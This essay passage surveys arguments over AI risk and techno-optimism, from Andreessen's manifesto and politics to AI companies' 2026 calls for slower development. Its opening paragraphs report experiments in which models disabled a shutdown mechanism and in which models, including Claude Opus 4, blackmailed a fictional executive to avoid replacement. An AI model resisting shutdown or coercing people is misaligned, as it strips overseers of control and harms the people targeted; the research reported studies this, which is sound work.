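In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI agents, tested the prediction about being switched off. Its researchers gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, suspected that the models had misunderstood their instructions. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they told the models plainly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and the models stopped resisting. Palisade's fuller paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), reported that several leading models sometimes interfered even when instructed not to, in one case in 97% of runs.

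These experiments are a laboratory version of the flight-booking example. The models had no history of fighting for survival, yet some of them acted to stay on because they had work to finish. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI won't act as if it had goals, though it isn't evidence that the models minded being switched off. The DeepMind result suggests that a clear instruction can often stop models from acting to stay on.

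An experiment by Anthropic is harder to explain this way. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. When the replacement would have had a different goal, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Some models tried to blackmail him even when the replacement would have had the same goal, so they were not simply protecting that goal.

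The models that used blackmail may have been imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many characters who will do almost anything to survive. If so, an AI can learn some of the traits that evolution gave humans without evolving itself. But the experimenters had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and they knew of no such blackmail in real use.

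## The interview's place in the argument over techno-optimism

None of these experiments existed when Roberts began interviewing people about AI in the spring of 2023, so his guests argued mostly from theory and from comparisons with the past. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and novelist, called AI a threat to humanity and disliked that profit-seeking companies controlled it. Yudkowsky expected a machine much smarter than people to kill everyone, and thought researchers would get only one chance to build one safely.

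Cowen told Roberts that AI was too new for anyone to foresee its effects, good or bad. He preferred to press ahead, and he wanted the pessimists to publish a formal model of the danger that others could examine. Andreessen was more confident, since he ruled out an AI ever deciding to kill us. Mowshowitz thought AI posed a serious danger of extinction but wanted faster progress in nearly everything else.

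### Thompson's interview

Ben Thompson also interviewed Andreessen about the essay that summer, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. In the introduction, Thompson told readers that he generally agreed with Andreessen, and that his attempts to get Andreessen to flesh out a few arguments might not satisfy everyone. Roberts came to his own interview doubting whether more intelligence makes life better.

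Thompson raised Andreessen's financial interest at the start. He said he had mostly avoided interviewing venture capitalists because they find it hard not to promote their own investments. Andreessen joked that Thompson's other guests were "pure as the driven snow", then said that his firm is a regulated investment adviser and that he tries not to mention specific companies. Not naming companies solves only part of the problem, because an investor can still argue for policies that would make all his companies more valuable.

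Andreessen also told Thompson how he came to see himself as a defender of technology. For the first 15 or 20 years of his career, he said, outsiders dismissed the industry's products as trivial, and then started calling them evil. He thought both attacks were wrong, but accepted that people in the industry now had to explain themselves.

The pandemic added to Andreessen's frustration. He wrote the essay "It's Time to Build" in April 2020, after New York City ran so short of protective gear that it asked people to donate rain ponchos for hospital staff. By 2023 he believed that the gowns and masks had probably made no difference, because the virus was airborne. That goes too far, since a well-fitted N95 mask filters out most airborne particles. He also complained that officials kept their rules long after the science behind them had changed. Someone who drew that lesson would expect a bad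 AI rule to be very hard to remove.

Most of the published argument has been about the essay, not the interview. Patel, for example, published his rebuttal almost four weeks before the episode came out. Roberts drew on the interview when he put Andreessen's arguments to Mowshowitz. In 2025, a reading group on AI run by Liberty Fund, which publishes EconTalk, also discussed the interview.

### The Dial of Progress

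Mowshowitz admired Cowen and Andreessen and couldn't understand why they were making what he thought were such weak arguments about AI. He suggested that they saw every dispute over restricting technology as part of a single fight. On this theory, a society has one dial for progress. Turning it up lets people build and invent without asking permission and leaves fewer people able to stop them. The same setting applies to housing, energy, medicine and AI.

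Suppose an economist believes that planning rules have made homes unaffordable, that nuclear regulators have made clean power too expensive, and that patients die waiting for drugs to be approved. She has noticed that each rule began with a reasonable concern about safety. A colleague asks her to support a narrow rule covering only the most powerful AI systems. She might think the rule sensible as written and still oppose it, because she expects legislators to pass something broader that protects big companies and does little to prevent human extinction. She also expects the public to conclude that technology is dangerous, which would make new reactors harder to build.

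If she is right about politics, it matters less to her whether each argument for AI is sound than which way it shifts the political balance. She may even defend AI more fiercely than housing, because she has already lost most of the fights over housing, while a programmer with a good idea needs far fewer permits than a property developer.

Cowen had said something similar about Covid. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson proposed letting small groups choose to be infected under controlled conditions, combined with isolation. Hanson wanted to discuss that specific policy, but Cowen replied that politics would turn it into a weak lockdown, because "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent" to the public.

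Mowshowitz shares the economist's view of housing, energy and medicine. He would turn the dial up as far as he is likely to be allowed, even if that meant speeding up AI too. He thinks a richer and more hopeful society would make better decisions about AI, because people would have more to lose and feel less need to gamble on one technology. But he would much rather have two dials, so that people could build houses and power stations quickly while taking more care with the most capable AI systems. He objects to bad arguments that dismiss the danger of AI, because making a narrow rule that works requires getting the details right.

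He offered the optimists a trade. People worried about extinction would campaign harder for progress in other fields and for the everyday benefits of AI. In return, the optimists would put more effort into those fields too, and help design good AI rules or at least stop ridiculing the attempt.

When they discussed the theory on EconTalk, Roberts suggested that the dial measures control, ranging from people making their own choices to someone else making choices for them. This reading fits Roberts's Hayekian outlook, and it explains how someone could think AI is dangerous and still oppose regulating it, if they most fear giving a central authority more power. It also makes the choice about AI harder, because if AI becomes the control layer for everything, as Andreessen predicts, a government that leaves the industry alone might let a few companies acquire the kind of control that he and Roberts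 both distrust.

Cowen denies that the theory describes him, but his denial is hard to weigh, because someone who believed in the dial would have a reason not to admit it in public. Like Andreessen's cult charge, the theory is about people's motives, though Mowshowitz also answered their arguments and called his own theory incomplete. A simpler possible explanation is that Andreessen and Cowen liked the conclusion and, as people often do, accepted the arguments for it too easily.

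The theory is too strong if it means people can't make exceptions. Most admirers of technology want tight controls on nuclear weapons and don't see this as opposing progress. Andreessen himself wants the law to punish people who make bioweapons. The harder question is whether a legislature could restrict a few very powerful AI systems without also burdening ordinary software.

### What the Manifesto added

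The New Atlantis' *Why the Progress Debate Goes Nowhere* describes Andreessen turning a dial marked "Progress" in his brain to the maximum when he wrote the Techno-Optimist Manifesto in October 2023. The manifesto broadened his June defense of AI to cover technology in general and the markets that fund it. He called the two together a "techno-capital machine" that produces endless growth, and he advocated far more energy, especially nuclear power, and a much larger human population.

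Andreessen was also harsher in the Manifesto than in the June essay about anyone who wants to slow AI down. In the essay, delay meant losing some of AI's benefits and perhaps the lead to China. In the Manifesto, he wrote that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented, had it not been blocked, are "a form of murder". Delay can cause deaths, as when a regulator holds up a good drug, but so can haste, as when a regulator approves a bad one. Andreessen counts only the deaths from delay, so his argument works only for someone who already agrees that AI is safe.

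The Manifesto also draws on two of the economists behind Roberts's doubts. Andreessen uses Hayek to argue that no central planner could run an economy, and he says he shares Sowell's "constrained vision", in which human nature sets limits that no reform can remove. But he also writes that more technology can solve any material problem, which is hard to reconcile with Sowell's view that there are only trade-offs.

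Its most disputed passage lists enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas and not bad people. They include sustainability, tech ethics, risk management and the precautionary principle. A Fortune columnist (2023) who also wanted abundance objected that ideas such as risk management need not prevent it and could help society choose how to reach it. The columnist also found Andreessen's description of his outlook as "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" implausible, because people have to settle the direction of progress through politics.

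Others were delighted. James Pethokoukis, who had just published *The Conservative Futurist*, wrote in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had yet to find a word in it to disagree with.

The political scientist Henry Farrell turned the cult charge on Andreessen. In a passage quoted in *Progress is good*, he called the Manifesto a creed for a "Religion of Progress" and counted 113 uses of "we believe". His charge has the same weakness as Andreessen's. Farrell's better point is that the Manifesto teaches investors and founders that profit and progress always go together. They often do, but a company can also profit by making an app hard to put down, which was one of Roberts's worries about convenient tools.

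Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, shares Andreessen's optimism but criticised his argument. In Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023), he agreed that innovation lifts people out of poverty, but thought Andreessen was wrong to suggest that enough growth would let everyone mostly ignore who gets the money and power. He argued that ignoring those questions limits growth itself. A dominant company that can buy its rivals, for instance, has less reason to improve its products. Andreessen made a similar complaint about big AI companies when he accused them of wanting a cartel.

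In the Manifesto, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates, with nearly all the rest going to everyone else. The figure is an average for the American economy in the second half of the twentieth century, so it may not hold for AI. If it does, it is a strong answer to people who think AI's owners will take all the gains. It is a much weaker answer to concerns about power, since a company could keep 2% of the value and still decide what a billion people's AI assistants tell them.

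### Andreessen in politics

Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who co-founded his firm, wrote in *The Little Tech Agenda* (July 2024) that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to start-ups. They backed Donald Trump for president that month, and on their podcast they discussed a dinner at which they had talked to him about AI. In the parts of the episode reproduced in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Andreessen said they had confirmed with Trump that he would repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump did so on his first day back in office.

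Horowitz recalled Trump telling them that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win, because a Chinese victory would be very bad. Horowitz basically agreed. He argued that governments should regulate AI when real problems appear, and compared acting earlier to banning cars because somebody might build one that went 500 miles an hour. He also said that nobody had built anything on the way to sentience, and that it would be wrong to deny children AI tutors because of what someone might invent later.

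This is a more practical argument than the one Andreessen gave Roberts, because it allows for eventual regulation. It works well for cars, since each crash harms only a few people and legislators can learn from it. But sentience is the wrong warning sign, because an AI can be dangerous without feeling anything.

Masnick argued in 2026 that Trump was now "shutting down AI" and that the two investors had wanted access and power all along. He pointed out how much of the podcast they spent complaining that Biden had never met them and that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission had turned down at least half a dozen requests. They obviously cared about access. But they also named a specific order they wanted repealed, and Andreessen had argued against such rules for a year, so policy very likely mattered to them too.

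In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The firm and other backers, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pledged more than $100 million. The firm is therefore paying to influence the rules, as are the companies Andreessen called bootleggers.

Andreessen also has a formal role through his seat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises the president but cannot make rules. Trump's January 2025 order creating the council made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, then David Sacks, another venture capitalist, one of its two chairs. When Andreessen appeared on a CSIS podcast, CSIS treated it as settled that AI could transform the world and asked who would lose out and whether institutions could cope with the disruption. Those questions are closer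 to Masnick's than to anything in the Manifesto.

His firm has not withdrawn the older arguments. In January 2026 it re-released the June 2023 conversation between Andreessen and Casado, with a summary that called fears of existential catastrophe misplaced. The same month it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a discussion of the Manifesto from October 2023 in which the two answered listeners' questions.

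### The companies ask for limits

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

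Amodei does not fit Andreessen's picture of a pessimist. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and create "a world of abundance", a claim Andreessen could have made. But Amodei takes Mowshowitz's side on the dial, because he wants those benefits and also wants special care with the systems that might produce them.

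The reaction in Washington was cool. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) told Amodei to "shut up and dribble".

Critics of the industry were suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of his company to bank supervision. Karpf replied that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Like Andreessen, Karpf distrusts executives who ask for rules, but he concludes that the public needs stronger rules that the executives don't control.

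Amodei's later proposals partly met that objection. By early December he was asking for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders said labs should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. The companies made their appeals on the same day. VandeHei and Allen (2026) concluded in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the builders did not trust themselves to control what they were making.

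Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. This is Andreessen's bootlegger charge from 2023, and the case for it is now stronger in one respect. When rival companies all agree to slow down, each saves money and keeps its place in the race, much as in a cartel whose members agree to produce less.

But companies would also ask for a common rule if they really feared the technology. Each might want to slow down but be unable to risk it unless the others did too. The request would be the same either way, so the details of the plan are better evidence of whom it would help. The 60- to 90-day wait would most hurt a company with a powerful new model that it planned to use at once, which describes the leaders better than a start-up. Compulsory audits could favour the leaders, who can more easily pay for the paperwork.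 Legislators could remove much of that advantage by requiring audits only of companies that spend very large sums on training a single model.
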